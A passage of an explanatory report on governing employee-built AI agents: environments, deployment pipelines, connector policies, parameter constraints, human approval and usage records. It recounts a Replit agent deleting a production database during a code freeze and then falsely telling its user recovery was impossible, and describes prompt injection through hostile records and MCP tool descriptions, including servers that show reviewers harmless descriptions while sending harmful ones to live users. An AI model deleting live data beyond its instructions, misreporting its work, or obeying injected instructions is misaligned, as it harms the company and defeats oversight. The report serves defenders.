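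An agent that runs by itself fails under the block, because nobody is there to sign in. In an environment with forty agents that people chat with and three that prepare weekly reports, turning on the block protects the data behind the forty but stops the three reports. Microsoft warns about this and recommends the block for sensitive or live environments with shared agents. A company that wants both kinds of agent would need to keep them in separate environments, since administrators can't exempt a single agent from the block.

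Microsoft has postponed the block's general availability several times. In its first notice, which the IT company itelio republished, Microsoft announced a preview for early August 2025 and general availability for that autumn. cloudscout.one's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2025) includes a notice of 27 August with a date of 19 September. By 8 October, the date was 30 October, according to a second notice on cloudscout.one. A later notice, also from itelio, lists 25 August 2026.

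Microsoft's product roadmap entry *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) still had the status "In development" on 12 August 2026. Whether Microsoft met the August date is unconfirmed. Customers could probably use the block earlier, since the roadmap dates the preview to September 2025 and the documentation from May 2026 gives full instructions. A central team can check whether the block is available by looking for "Control maker credential options" among its environment's features.

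A separate setting with a similar name controls how people sign in to the agent itself. Microsoft's *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"* (2026) describes a preview option that makes builders use Microsoft's integrated sign-in. With some other sign-in methods, a stranger who opens the chat can see a message from the builder before signing in. The option removes that message, and published agents that don't comply stop responding until a builder fixes them.

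The help-desk agent that didn't require sign-in almost certainly reached the customer database through a stored account. Sign-in would have kept strangers out, but every employee who signed in would still have had that account's access. A central team needs to control both who can open the agent and which account it uses.

### An identity for the agent itself

An agent that runs under its builder's account depends on that person's access. If the builder moves to another department and loses access to the customer database, the agent loses it too. If IT suspends the account after a suspicious sign-in, the agent may stop as well. If the builder becomes a manager with access to salaries, a broadly configured agent may gain that access without anyone editing its settings.

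An account that belongs to the agent avoids these problems. Microsoft's version is Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own entries in the directory that holds employees' work accounts. It became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). Microsoft says these identities start with limited permissions and administrators then assign them access. Administrators can use access packages, which are bundles of permissions with rules about who or what may hold them. They can also cut off one agent without locking out its builder.

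An agent can have its own identity and still act with a user's permissions. Microsoft creates an Agent ID for each Copilot Studio agent as soon as a builder makes it, even before publication. But most of the connectors these agents use for mail, calendars, SharePoint and Teams act with the user's permissions. The agent's own identity mainly lets administrators see the agent, review which kinds of access its connectors have, and apply sign-in policies to it. Administrators therefore can't assume from an agent's directory entry that it uses its own identity to access other systems.

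When an agent acts as itself, Leila can still obtain whatever the agent's account can read, which in the 900-file example includes 155 files she isn't allowed to open. The confused deputy problem also remains, because the file store checks the agent's permissions, not hers. But someone can now set the account's access to suit the agent's job, which nobody can do with Maya's account without affecting her own work.

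Someone still has to decide how broad that access should be. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that organisations mostly decide this implicitly, through the permissions they grant when they deploy an agent, and can't check later whether those permissions still fit. They favour granting access when a task needs it and removing it when the task ends, which would limit how long an account holds a dangerous permission. But someone or something must still work out what the task needs, and an agent that runs at six in the morning can't wait for a person to approve the request.

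How much access an agent's account needs depends on whether the agent should tell users things they can't already read. An agent that answers questions about holiday entitlement might need 40 files that all staff can open, and an account limited to those files gives nobody extra access. An agent that tells sales staff whether a customer has paid needs finance records that they can't open. The safer design there is a tool that takes an invoice number and returns only "paid" or "unpaid". If the builder instead gives the agent's account the whole finance folder because that is quicker to set up, the agent will still answer the question correctly, so nobody testing it will notice the extra access.

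## Environments: keeping building apart from live use

A builder who tests an agent on live systems can cause damage before anyone else uses the agent. Central teams try to prevent this by having staff build agents in one environment and run the finished ones in another. In Microsoft's Power Platform, every Copilot Studio agent belongs to an environment. According to Microsoft, the environment determines where the agent's data is, who can edit the agent and which connectors it may use.

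Programmers have separated their work this way for decades. They write code in a development environment, try it in a test environment and install it in production, where customers or staff use it. If a half-finished payroll program deletes every salary in the development database, the company loses only made-up data.

The separation should guarantee two things:

- Mistakes in building can't touch live data.
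- The version that goes live is the version that people tested.

Keeping mistakes away from live data depends on what the agents in the building environment can reach. If R is all the data they can change through any connection, and L is the live data, the guarantee holds only if

R ∩ L = ∅

A separate environment doesn't ensure that building stays apart from live use. It has its own tables, but its connectors reach other systems, and most employees have only one work mailbox, so a builder's unfinished agent can email real customers during a test.

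### A live database deleted from development

Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions, lacked this separation in July 2025. Jason Lemkin was using it for his business, SaaStr. On 18 July he wrote on X that it had deleted SaaStr's entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. Two days later, in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced, Replit's chief executive Amjad Masad confirmed that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database". The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still delete live records.

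According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. He suspected that the agent had made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live code. In a post quoted by The Stack, he said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is a fair claim about agents in development, because they can't delete anything from a live database they can't access. The separation doesn't protect against an agent that is already live and has that access.

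This is better evidence than most stories about agents running out of control because the customer and the vendor agree on what happened. However, Lemkin's coding agent probably had more direct control over a database than most office agents have.

ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* mentions an apparently worse case at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a large production database and its backups in nine seconds. ITPro doesn't explain how the agent got access to them, so it is unclear whether separate environments would have helped. A central team can still keep backups out of reach of every account that an agent uses.

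### The default environment

Every organisation on the Power Platform automatically gets a default environment. Microsoft classes it as a special type of production environment and gives all licensed users the Environment Maker role in it. Employees can therefore build agents in the same place their colleagues run finished ones. According to a Microsoft support article, the role also lets them delete any solution (a package of agents, apps and workflows), including those made by colleagues.

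A company may be using an environment labelled "production" for tests, so the label doesn't reliably identify live environments. Microsoft points out that an environment's type determines its features, not its purpose.

Microsoft now advises companies to use environment routing to move builders out of the default environment. When an employee opens Copilot Studio, routing sends them to a personal developer environment and creates one if necessary. Microsoft's *Develop a tenant environment strategy to adopt Power Platform at scale* compares sharing the default environment to a whole company keeping its documents in one OneDrive folder.

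The default environment stays open even with routing. Any builder not covered by a routing rule goes there, according to Microsoft documentation quoted in *Control 2.15*, a governance guide for financial firms. If a company writes rules only for marketing and finance, a support worker who starts building an agent will end up in the default environment.

### Settings that builders can't change

Routing makes each builder the administrator of their own environment. Without a further control, builders could loosen its settings themselves.

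Microsoft lets an administrator turn an environment into a managed environment, which adds paid features such as sharing limits and pipelines. Managed environments can then go into an environment group. Microsoft's *Environment groups* explains that when an administrator publishes a rule for a group, the matching setting becomes read-only in each of the group's environments. Only someone with rights over the whole group can change the setting.

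A company might put 800 personal environments in one group and its live environments in another. Microsoft suggests looser rules for development and stricter ones for production. Production rules can block previews of new features and direct changes to what people have installed. The second guarantee depends on blocking direct changes, because someone who can edit a live agent can bypass every test.

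An environment can belong to only one group, and a group's rules allow no exceptions. If one builder needs a higher sharing limit, an administrator has to move their environment to a group with a different rule. Taking the environment out of its group without adding it to another would keep its old settings but unlock them, so the builder, as its administrator, could change any of them, not just the sharing limit.

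### Promotion through a pipeline

Promotion means moving an agent from a building or test environment to the live one. Power Platform does this with pipelines, which an administrator sets up and builders run:

1. The builder puts the agent in a solution and submits a request to deploy it. They also supply the connections it will use in the next environment.
2. The platform exports the solution, stores a copy and checks for problems such as missing parts.
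3. If the administrator has set up an approval step, the request stays pending until someone accepts or rejects it.
4. The platform installs the solution in the test environment.
5. After testing, the builder requests deployment to the live environment, and the platform installs the same exported file there.

Microsoft says nobody can alter the exported solution file and that it must pass through the stages in order. If a builder fixes something after testing, that creates a new file, which has to start again from the first stage. The file leaves out the contents of the solution's data tables, so made-up customer records stay in development. Connections can differ at each stage, so the agent may go live with an account that nobody used in testing.

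The approval step relies on what Microsoft calls delegated deployment. According to Microsoft's *Deploy pipelines as a service principal or pipeline owner*, the platform installs the solution as a designated account instead of as the builder, and that account owns the live copy. Builders may have no access to the live copy until an administrator shares it with them, which keeps them from editing a live agent. However, the designated account needs the System Administrator role in every environment it deploys to, so anyone who gains control of it can change everything there.

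Microsoft supplies the approval mechanism, but each company decides what the approver checks. An administrator builds an automated workflow that passes the request to an approver and returns a yes or no. The platform would accept a workflow that always returns yes. Administrators can also add checks, such as a security scan, before the export and just before installation. Pluto Security notes that Copilot Studio has no formal review process by default.

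### The help-desk agent goes through the stages

At a company with all these controls, the support worker who built the help-desk agent with no sign-in would start in a personal environment, where a group rule might let her share the agent with two colleagues. She would connect it to an MCP server that reads a test database of 200 invented customers.

If the company's only MCP server reads the live database, the agent looks up real customers from its first test onwards. A pipeline won't create a test database, so someone has to build one and keep it up to date.

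When she submits the agent, a reviewer opens it in the test environment without signing in and asks for a customer's record, which the agent provides. Because anyone with the link could do the same, the reviewer rejects the request to move it to the live environment and leaves her a comment. She turns on sign-in, switches the database connection to end-user credentials and submits a new version, which goes through the test environment again. After approval, the designated account installs it in the live environment with a connection to the real database.

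The reviewer found the problem by trying to use the agent as someone who had never seen it before would. A reviewer who had read only its name and description would probably have approved it.

### Microsoft's three zones

Such a review would be excessive for an agent that summarises its builder's own meeting notes. Microsoft's zoned strategy therefore sorts agents into three groups with different rules.

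| Zone | Who builds | What the agents are for | Tools | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen development | Anyone | Personal and team productivity, using content the builder can already open | Agent Builder, SharePoint | Read-only, private |
| Partnered development | Trained employees whom IT has approved, with a coach | Other teams and departments | Copilot Studio | IT-managed review, deployment to secure environments that IT manages |
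| Professional development | Professional developers | Critical work across the organisation | Microsoft Foundry Agent Service, Copilot Studio | The organisation's standard development and release process, strongest security controls |

The boundary of the citizen zone is unclear, since Microsoft includes agents for a team but also says that agents there stay private. Microsoft's earlier version, in *Evolving Power Platform Governance for AI Agents*, put less weight on who builds the agent and named the zones personal productivity, collaboration and enterprise managed.

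Wallace and McLendon (2026), both Microsoft employees, propose in *Copilot Studio Governance for Public Sector* that risk, not role, should determine who approves an agent. Builders would approve their own low-risk agents, while IT or security would have to approve those that act on behalf of users or access restricted data.

Sorting agents by builder and sorting them by risk can give different results. An HR manager's private agent that reads salary files could fit the citizen zone, because it is read-only and uses files she can already open, but by risk it would need approval. A professional developer's agent that posts the canteen menu would need much less scrutiny than its builder's zone suggests. Sorting by builder is easier to enforce, because a platform can check someone's role but can't easily tell how sensitive an agent's work is. Sorting by risk therefore depends on builders describing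 their agents honestly and accurately. Wallace and McLendon also want a co-owner to review each change to a published agent and record it in a log.

### How Microsoft applies tiers to its own staff

Microsoft's IT organisation moved its own builders out of the default environment by April 2025. Microsoft's *Personal Developer Environments* reports that more than 100,000 personal environments now belong to one environment group. The company automatically deletes any Copilot agent outside an approved environment.

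Microsoft says that after routing began, the creation of new automated workflows rose by 32% month over month and new activity in the default environment fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that routing moved people out of that environment, but weaker evidence that it encouraged them to build, because Microsoft was also promoting these tools to its staff. The 32% figure does not include agents.

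Microsoft classes employees' agents as personal, business-unit or company-wide. It says that everyone has the same settings and tools for personal agents, and that software does most of the checking. For wider use, specialists assess the agent's security and privacy, carry out threat modelling (a systematic search for ways to attack the agent) and review it against Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. Jake Visser, an architect at Microsoft, says that if an employee is building a service, the company has to "manage it like a service".

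### Drafts and versions in ChatGPT

ChatGPT workspace agents offer a simpler kind of separation, in which builders edit a draft while users keep running the last published version. Builders can preview the draft before publishing it, and if the new version turns out badly, they can republish an earlier one from the version history.

This protects users from half-finished instructions, but not the systems the agent connects to. OpenAI describes no separate data or connections for drafts. When a builder previews an agent that edits a sales spreadsheet, the agent is presumably editing the real spreadsheet. By default, the agent asks for approval before each write action, and that approval may be the only safeguard for live data during a test. Republishing an old version restores the agent's instructions but doesn't undo changes to the spreadsheet.

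A builder can get closer to separate environments by duplicating the agent and connecting the copy to a test account and a test spreadsheet. But OpenAI describes no way to move changes from the copy to the original, so the builder would have to repeat them by hand and could make a mistake.

ChatGPT also doesn't require a second person to publish a change, so an editor whose role allows publishing can put one live alone. A beta plugin for Codex, OpenAI's AI programming tool, can publish a workspace agent on request but can't preview one, so someone who works only in Codex could publish a change without having run it.

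### What can change after the test

A pipeline ensures that the live package is the same one that was tested. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the user's words, the records it reads, the tool descriptions an MCP server sends, and the model, none of which is in the package.

If the help-desk agent answers 50 test questions correctly, its true error rate is probably below 6%, because an agent that failed 6% of the time would get through 50 questions without an error only about once in 20 attempts (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 200 questions a day, a 6% error rate would still mean 12 wrong answers a day. This estimate also assumes that live questions and records resemble the test ones. The most obvious difference is in the records. Invented customers have tidy names and short notes, while real records contain pasted email chains, contradictions and possibly text that an attacker wrote for an agent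 to find. Passing tests on clean records doesn't show whether the agent would obey such text.

More realistic data would make a better test. Microsoft's sandbox environments support copying, so a central team could test on a copy of the live tables. But that would expose customers' details to testers, possibly under looser rules. Removing names and account numbers would help, but personal details in free-text notes are harder to find. A safer option is to add deliberately messy and hostile records to the invented ones.

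MCP servers can change an agent without anyone at the company editing it. Pluto found that Copilot Studio fetches a server's tool descriptions at the start of every chat session and gives them to the model. The builder sees the descriptions when adding the server, but the server's operator can change them later without anyone having to approve the agent again. Microsoft documents this automatic updating, which is useful when a company improves its own tools. But an attacker who gains control of an outside server could add instructions for the agent to a description.

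The server can also detect testing because, according to Pluto, Copilot Studio identifies itself when it connects and uses a different channel name for its test chat than for live conversations. A hostile server could send harmless descriptions to testers and harmful ones to users, so even a careful reviewer would see nothing wrong. Pluto names no company where this has happened, but the weakness follows from how the connection works.

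Pluto recommends using servers that the company runs itself where possible, and comparing the tool descriptions each day with a stored copy. For an outside server, the daily check would have to look like a live conversation, since a hostile server could recognise the checking program and send it the original description. A platform could guard against changed descriptions by storing the approved ones and blocking any tool whose description no longer matches. Pluto found no monitoring of such changes in the builder's screens.

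A model update can also change how an agent behaves, even if its instructions and tools stay the same. The model runs on the vendor's servers, so a package can specify which model to use but can't contain it. When a vendor replaces the model, an agent that used to ask which of two customers named Schmidt the user meant might start choosing one without asking. Rolling back won't help if the old model is no longer available. The central team can keep the test questions, run them again after each model change, and compare the answers. This works only if the team learns of the change and still has a test environment with suitable data.

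Some agents never go through a pipeline, because a pipeline starts only when a builder asks to deploy something. Suppose a finance worker builds an agent in her personal environment to reconcile invoices and shares it with two colleagues, and soon the team can't close the quarter without it. By Visser's standard the agent has become a service, but she has no reason to ask to deploy it. A sharing limit can prompt her to ask, since she needs the central team's help to add a third colleague. But the limit doesn't apply if the agent emails its results to 30 people, because only three people use the agent itself.

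From 24 April 2026, owners of personal developer environments get warnings after 60 days without activity, according to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio. If nobody responds, the platform disables the environment and eventually deletes it. An administrator then has up to seven days to recover it. An agent used only at the end of each quarter is idle for about 90 days at a time. If its builder is on leave when the warnings arrive, and the administrators who also receive them don't recognise the environment, the agent may be gone before the team learns of the problem.

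## Limits on connectors, actions and data

An agent that has gone through a pipeline can still use every tool its builder gave it, in whatever order the model chooses, so central teams also limit the tools. They can restrict which connectors an agent uses, which actions it takes through each one and what values it puts into an action. They can also require a person's approval before an action runs.

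On the Power Platform, the broadest of these limits is the data policy, an administrator's rule on which connectors builders may use and which they may combine. A company starts without one, and Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities* says that every connector is available to every builder by default.

### Three groups of connectors

A data policy sorts connectors into three groups, called Business, Non-Business and Blocked. Nobody can use a Blocked connector. Builders can combine connectors from the same group, but they can't mix Business with Non-Business. If A is the set of connectors in an agent and g(c) is the group of connector c, the agent complies only if

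g(c) ≠ Blocked for every c in A, and g(c) is the same for every c in A

Microsoft points out that "Business" and "Non-Business" are only labels. An administrator could swap the two groups' contents and nothing would change for builders.

Limits on connectors are meant to stop data passing between services. In Microsoft's *Connector classification*, an administrator puts SharePoint and Salesforce in Business and Gmail in Non-Business. Builders can then move data between SharePoint and Salesforce, but they can't make anything that uses both SharePoint and Gmail.

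Suppose a support team wants an agent that looks up customers in a database, emails them through Outlook, and tracks parcels on a courier's website. It reaches the courier's website through the HTTP connector, which can send web requests to any address. The table shows which combinations of connectors a builder could use under four possible policies.

| Policy | Database and mail | Database and web request | Mail and web request | All three |
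|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, all three in Non-Business | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Database and mail in Business, web request in Non-Business | yes | no | no | no |
| Database in Business, mail and web request in Non-Business | no | no | yes | no |
| Database and mail in Business, web request Blocked | yes | no | no | no |

A new policy puts every connector in Non-Business, so it restricts nothing until an administrator moves some of them. The second and fourth policies give the same results here, but the second still lets someone build an agent that only makes web requests, such as a currency converter.

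Either policy stops an agent from reading customer records and posting them to an arbitrary website. The support team would have to put the parcel lookup in a separate agent, or ask for a connector that reaches only the courier and belongs to the Business group. Neither policy stops the agent from emailing customer records to a stranger. Moving the mail connector to Non-Business would, but then no agent could both look up a customer and email them.

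Data policies can't block the connectors for Outlook, SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive or Dataverse, the Power Platform's own database. Administrators can only choose whether to put them in the Business or Non-Business group. Microsoft advises leaving Non-Business as the default group for newly released connectors. If the company has moved its sensitive connectors to Business, a new connector then can't access Business data until someone has assessed it.

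### How policies combine and take effect

Data policies apply to environments rather than people, so a company that wants only HR staff to use a payroll connector has to give them their own environment. The policies also can't distinguish a connection to a test database from one to the live database, so they don't provide the separation between test and live data that a building environment needs.

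Several policies can cover the same environment, and an agent must comply with all of them. Suppose a company-wide policy puts the database and mail in Business and web requests in Non-Business. The administrator of one environment adds a policy with mail and web requests in Business and the database in Non-Business. The first policy allows only the database with mail, and the second allows only mail with web requests, so builders there cannot combine any two of the three connectors in one agent. Microsoft recommends as few policies per environment as possible, partly because such combinations make the errors builders see hard to understand.

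When an agent breaks a policy, Copilot Studio shows the builder an error and disables the Publish button. According to Microsoft's *Data policies*, the platform also rechecks existing agents after a policy change and suspends any that no longer comply, usually within an hour, though this can take up to 24 hours in the largest organisations. Microsoft used to exempt some agents from enforcement but no longer does.

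Some entries in data policies are switches for Copilot Studio features rather than actual connectors. Blocking the one named "Chat without Microsoft Entra ID authentication in Copilot Studio" would have prevented the support worker from publishing the help-desk agent without sign-in. Other entries control whether agents can use public websites as a source of answers or be published to particular channels, such as WhatsApp. Microsoft tells administrators to block the connector named "Microsoft Copilot Studio" to stop builders from adding event triggers, but it also lists that connector among those that data policies can't block. A central team that relies on this switch should test it by trying to add a trigger.

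Microsoft's newer advanced connector policies instead block everything except what an administrator has allowed. They can restrict Outlook and the other connectors that ordinary data policies can't block, and they also apply to individual actions and MCP servers. Microsoft announced their general availability in June 2026. However, according to an update to a notice that itelio republished, which gives 4 June as the date, the feature "has been disabled" and a new date will follow. Whether it has since returned is unconfirmed, so administrators need to check their own admin centre.

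### Blocking single actions

A mail connector typically offers separate actions for reading, sending and deleting messages. Action control in a data policy lets an administrator allow some of a connector's actions and block others. An agent could then read a mailbox to sort complaints without being able to send anything.

Microsoft's security researchers recommend action control as a defence against agents that email data to outsiders. But Microsoft offers it only for connectors that a data policy can block, so an administrator can use it to turn off sending in Gmail but not in Outlook, the mail connector that a company on Microsoft 365 is most likely to use. Where advanced connector policies are available, they would let administrators turn off sending in Outlook too.

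Connectors gain actions as their makers update them, so administrators have to decide what happens to new ones. In ChatGPT, they can turn on all of an app's read actions, all of its write actions, or individual actions. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that selecting all read actions also selects a setting that enables future read actions automatically. Selecting all read and all write actions does the same for every future action. Administrators can instead keep new actions off until someone has reviewed them, which avoids the problem of a Claude role that gains each new feature.

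Even a read action can send data out of the company. If an agent searches an outside service for "Meyer GmbH unpaid invoice 48,000 euros", the service's operator receives the search text.

### Limits on what an action may contain

Turning off sending would also stop the support agent from doing its job. A finer limit leaves the action on but restricts its parameters, which are the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as a recipient or a file name. The platform checks these values against a rule before passing the call on.

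OpenAI's main example is an email tool whose recipient field accepts only addresses in an approved domain. A company can also restrict file sharing to colleagues, or let an agent fetch only from the company's own code repositories on GitHub. These rules still work when a prompt injection succeeds. If the hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice fools the model, the platform still rejects an email to an unapproved address, because it checks only the address. OpenAI also tells the model about the rules beforehand, so the agent can explain to a user why it can't do something.

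Administrators can set parameter constraints for the whole ChatGPT workspace, and builders can set further ones for their own agents. A builder describes the restriction in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before saving it.

A rule for the whole workspace has to suit every agent in it. If the support agent must email customers, administrators can't limit all email to the company's domain. OpenAI's whitepaper suggests that administrators can vary constraints by role, which would let them exempt the support staff. If they can't, they depend on every other builder to add the email limit.

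Small errors in a rule can defeat it. A rule that only checks that the address contains the company's domain would also accept a longer domain that an attacker has registered to begin with the company's. If the email tool has a separate field for copies, a rule on the main recipient doesn't restrict that field. A builder without programming training may not notice either problem in a generated rule, but can find both by asking the agent to send a test email for each.

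### What comes back from a connector

Parameter constraints limit the requests an agent sends to a connector but do not restrict what the connector returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks an agent from searching email for the term "confidential". The agent can still receive an email containing that word through another permitted search.

Suppose a colleague asks this agent for messages about a project called Falcon. The agent searches for "Falcon", which the rule allows, and gets twelve emails, three of them marked confidential. The model reads all three, and the agent may summarise them in its answer. The builder wanted to keep confidential mail away from the agent, but the rule only blocks searches for one word and doesn't filter the results.

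Constraining a request parameter does limit the results when that parameter selects the data. For example, an agent allowed to read only one specific Google Doc cannot retrieve any other. OpenAI's whitepaper also describes limiting email search to messages from approved senders, which works the same way if the mail system applies the sender filter.

Even then, nobody checks the content. Anyone who can edit the permitted document can add salary figures or an instruction for the agent. An approved colleague may forward a stranger's message. A company can reliably keep confidential mail from the agent only by connecting the agent through an account that can't open that mail.

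### Approval by a person

A platform can pause and ask a person before an agent takes actions that are sometimes right and sometimes harmful. ChatGPT workspace agents ask before every write action by default, a setting called "Always ask". The builder can change it to "Never ask" or choose which write actions need approval.

OpenAI's whitepaper states without qualification that ChatGPT requires user confirmation for external write actions. For workspace agents, this is only the default. Builders can turn it off, and they are often the people the prompts annoy most. They may also have a practical reason, because nobody is there to approve a scheduled agent's actions. Administrators can set how freely ChatGPT uses apps in general, from asking before every read and write to asking only before important actions. A central team should test whether that setting overrides a builder's choice of "Never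 ask".

Claude Enterprise leaves less to individual members' discretion. In each new Cowork task, members must approve connector tools that can write. An organisation's owner can let them grant permanent approval, but that setting is off by default, and approvals saved earlier stop working while it is off. Because members approve a tool for a whole task rather than a single use, one approval may cover many emails.

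Read-only tools don't need this approval, but Cowork recognises a tool as such only if the connector labels it read-only. Anthropic says most custom connectors don't label their tools. If a company's own connector only looks up holiday balances, staff will still have to approve it in every task until its programmers add the label. This errs on the safe side, but whoever writes the connector sets the label, so a tool that deletes records would presumably run without a prompt if it were labelled read-only.

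Copilot Studio starts from the opposite default. Pluto Security found that its "Ask end user before running" option is set to No.

An approval protects the company only if the person giving it reads the request. OpenAI's security overview and Anthropic's guide for Cowork administrators give no figures on how often people refuse requests, so they don't show whether staff judge them or approve them by habit. The number of requests could easily be a problem. An agent that updates a ticket and sends an email for each of 200 questions a day would need 400 approvals, which would take over an hour at ten seconds each. Letting it update tickets without approval would halve that number and leave only the emails to check.

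A company can collect its own evidence by having Claude Cowork send a record of people's approval decisions to its monitoring tools. A high approval rate wouldn't by itself prove carelessness, because careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was sound. A better test is to plant requests that are plainly wrong, such as an email of customer records to an unknown address, and count how many people approve. The company would need to use invented records and a mailbox it controls.

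### Connectors that can reach almost anything

Data policies identify connectors by name, but some connectors can do the work of many others. Let r(c) be everything that an agent can reach or do through connector c. With a set A of allowed connectors, the agent's total reach is

reach(A) = ⋃ r(c), over every c in A

Blocking a connector does not block actions that another allowed connector can also perform. If an administrator blocks the Salesforce connector but allows the HTTP connector, a builder with credentials for Salesforce's API can still read the same customer records through HTTP requests. The agent would comply with the policy because it doesn't use the blocked connector.

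Microsoft's security researchers list risky HTTP requests among ten common mistakes in building agents. They say builders copy a sample request, or want flexibility while testing, and end up calling important Microsoft services directly. These requests often bypass the validation and identity controls of ready-made connectors. The researchers do not say how many agents make such requests.

An administrator can limit which addresses the HTTP connector can reach. Microsoft's *Connector endpoint filtering (preview)* describes an ordered list of address patterns, each marked Allow or Deny, with a final rule for all other addresses. The final rule is Allow unless the administrator changes it. For the support team's agent, the list could allow the courier's address and deny everything else.

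The filter checks only fixed addresses that a builder enters while designing the agent. Microsoft doesn't apply the rules to an address stored in a variable, which the agent fills in as it runs. Pluto found that the HTTP step in Copilot Studio accepts addresses that users supply, so a person chatting with the agent could choose where the request goes. The filter will therefore catch a builder who pastes in the wrong address by mistake, but not one who bypasses the filter on purpose.

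The filter also covers SQL Server databases, which builders can identify by the server's machine name or numeric address. If an administrator blocks only the machine name, builders can still reach the database by entering the numeric address.

A simpler approach, which Microsoft suggests, is to block the HTTP connector in most environments and allow it in a separate one with a short list of builders. This may break workflows that call other workflows, because they depend on the same connector.

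A broad MCP server causes a similar problem. Copilot Studio reaches MCP servers through connectors, so blocking the connector also blocks the server's tools. But if an administrator approves a customer database server with a tool that accepts any database query, the approval covers everything the account behind the server can do. ChatGPT's parameter constraints also work on custom MCP servers, but they are hard to write for a tool that takes free text. A rule against the word "salary" doesn't stop a query that requests every column in the staff table. A narrow tool, such as the one that returns only "paid" or "unpaid" for an invoice number, needs no such rule.

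Builders on the Power Platform can also create custom connectors, which link to systems that Microsoft's catalogue doesn't cover. A company-wide data policy sorts these by address, but its default setting, "Ignore", leaves them out of both the Business and Non-Business groups. Unless another policy classifies them, builders can combine them with connectors from either group. Someone could therefore use a custom connector to an outside service alongside the customer database, even though the policy forbids combining Business and Non-Business connectors. Administrators can prevent this by changing the default to Blocked and listing the addresses they accept.

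In ChatGPT, only workspace owners or administrators can add a custom MCP server, according to OpenAI's whitepaper. OpenAI doesn't vet these servers and advises companies to treat any data sent to one as shared externally. An organisation can restrict which internet domains Claude Cowork may contact, but the restriction doesn't apply to MCP servers, web search or the tool that fetches web pages, so an MCP server may still send data to a domain the organisation hasn't permitted.

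Microsoft's advanced connector policies cover neither HTTP nor custom connectors. An administrator who uses them to allow thirty connectors and block the rest still needs an ordinary data policy for HTTP. Without one, builders can send a web request to a service whose connector is blocked.

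## Usage records: inventories, analytics, audit logs and traces

When an agent fills in a web address while it runs, an administrator can't check the address beforehand, so the central team can learn where the request went only from a record of the run. Managed platforms keep several kinds of record, and a team can easily have three of them but lack the one it needs. The table shows invented entries for the help-desk agent that went live without sign-in.

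| Record | Question for the central team | Entry for the help-desk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which agents exist, who owns them and what are their settings? | Live, owned by a support worker, no sign-in |
| Usage analytics | How often do people use an agent, and how many people? | 40 people, 600 runs in March |
| Audit log | Who changed what, and when? | Owner turned sign-in off on 3 March at 14:10 |
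| Execution trace | What did the agent do in one run? | Searched the customer table for "Schmidt", returned two addresses |

Suppose an agent's weekly runs jump from 150 to 900. The analytics show the jump but not its cause. The inventory may show that the agent is now available in a busy Teams channel, and the audit log may show who put it there. Only the traces show whether the new users are asking ordinary support questions or copying out the customer list.

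### Finding out which agents exist

Owners and administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can see in the admin console which agents exist and how people use them, according to OpenAI. They can also unpublish or delete an agent there. A company's own software can query the Compliance API, an interface for fetching records, which returns the full configuration of every agent. A central team should be able to use it to find every agent whose builder has set write actions to "Never ask", though the team would have to write that search itself.

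Microsoft says the Agent 365 registry covers agents from different platforms and shows who built each one, who can use it and what data it can reach. Microsoft's Power Platform admin centre lists agents, apps and workflows across environments. Ready-made searches in Microsoft Defender find agents with risky settings.

Pluto Security has published a query that lists every active agent in an environment, along with each agent's sign-in mode, where 0 means no sign-in. The help-desk agent would appear with a 0. The query covers one environment at a time, so a company with 800 personal environments would need a script to run it 800 times.

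Employees can also read part of the inventory. Pluto found that anyone with an ordinary work account can get the names and IDs of all the company's published Copilot Studio agents from the Entra directory in one request. A name like "Payroll-HR-Assistant-Prod-US" would help an attacker who has taken over one such account. Pluto recommends neutral names, such as "CopilotAgent-7A3F". The central team would then need a second list to know what each agent does. If a company gave neutral names only to its sensitive agents, those names would reveal which agents are sensitive.

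Anthropic organises its Claude Cowork records by person and session, not by named agent. A central team would probably have to use records of skill use and scheduled tasks to work out which recurring jobs staff have set up there.

### Counting use

ChatGPT counts each agent's runs and unique users, and shows both figures to the agent's builder and to administrators. Either figure can mislead without the other. An agent scheduled to run every five minutes makes 288 runs a day, possibly without anyone reading its output, while an agent that 30 people each ask one question a day makes only 30 runs and may matter more to the company.

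Administrators can see Cowork sessions and active users on a dashboard. The separate Analytics API gives figures for each person and shows how often people use each skill and connector, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. The engagement figures go back at most 90 days, so a company has to save them itself to compare one year with the next. Anthropic's *Get Activity Summaries* adds that the data usually runs a day behind and may change by a few percent over the following days. In Copilot Studio, each agent has its own analytics page, which a manager can open with the Analytics Viewer role.

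Spending can reveal a fault that nobody has reported. ChatGPT workspace agents use credits according to how often they run, how much text they process and which tools they use. In April 2026, OpenAI said administrators could see the total credits used by all agents and would soon see the credits used by each one. It offered no budget cap or alert for a single agent. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore use up credits that other agents need, and its run count would probably be the best clue to which agent was responsible.

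None of these figures measures the quality of the agent's work. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* relays an example from *Reimagine 2026*, a report for which AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. One organisation, observed early in its use of AI, appeared 88% "adopted" but produced better work in fewer than one in 5,000 sessions. The article doesn't explain how the work was judged, and the figure covers one organisation's use of AI in general, so it doesn't show how often employee-built agents are useful. It is still a strong reason not to report adoption as success.

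A low count can also mislead, because the invoice agent that the finance team depends on may run on only four days a year. To learn whether an agent is worth keeping, a central team can sample 50 of its runs at random and ask the people who received the results whether they used them and whether they had to correct them. This takes an afternoon per agent, so it is more practical for the twenty most used agents than for all of them.

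### Logging changes

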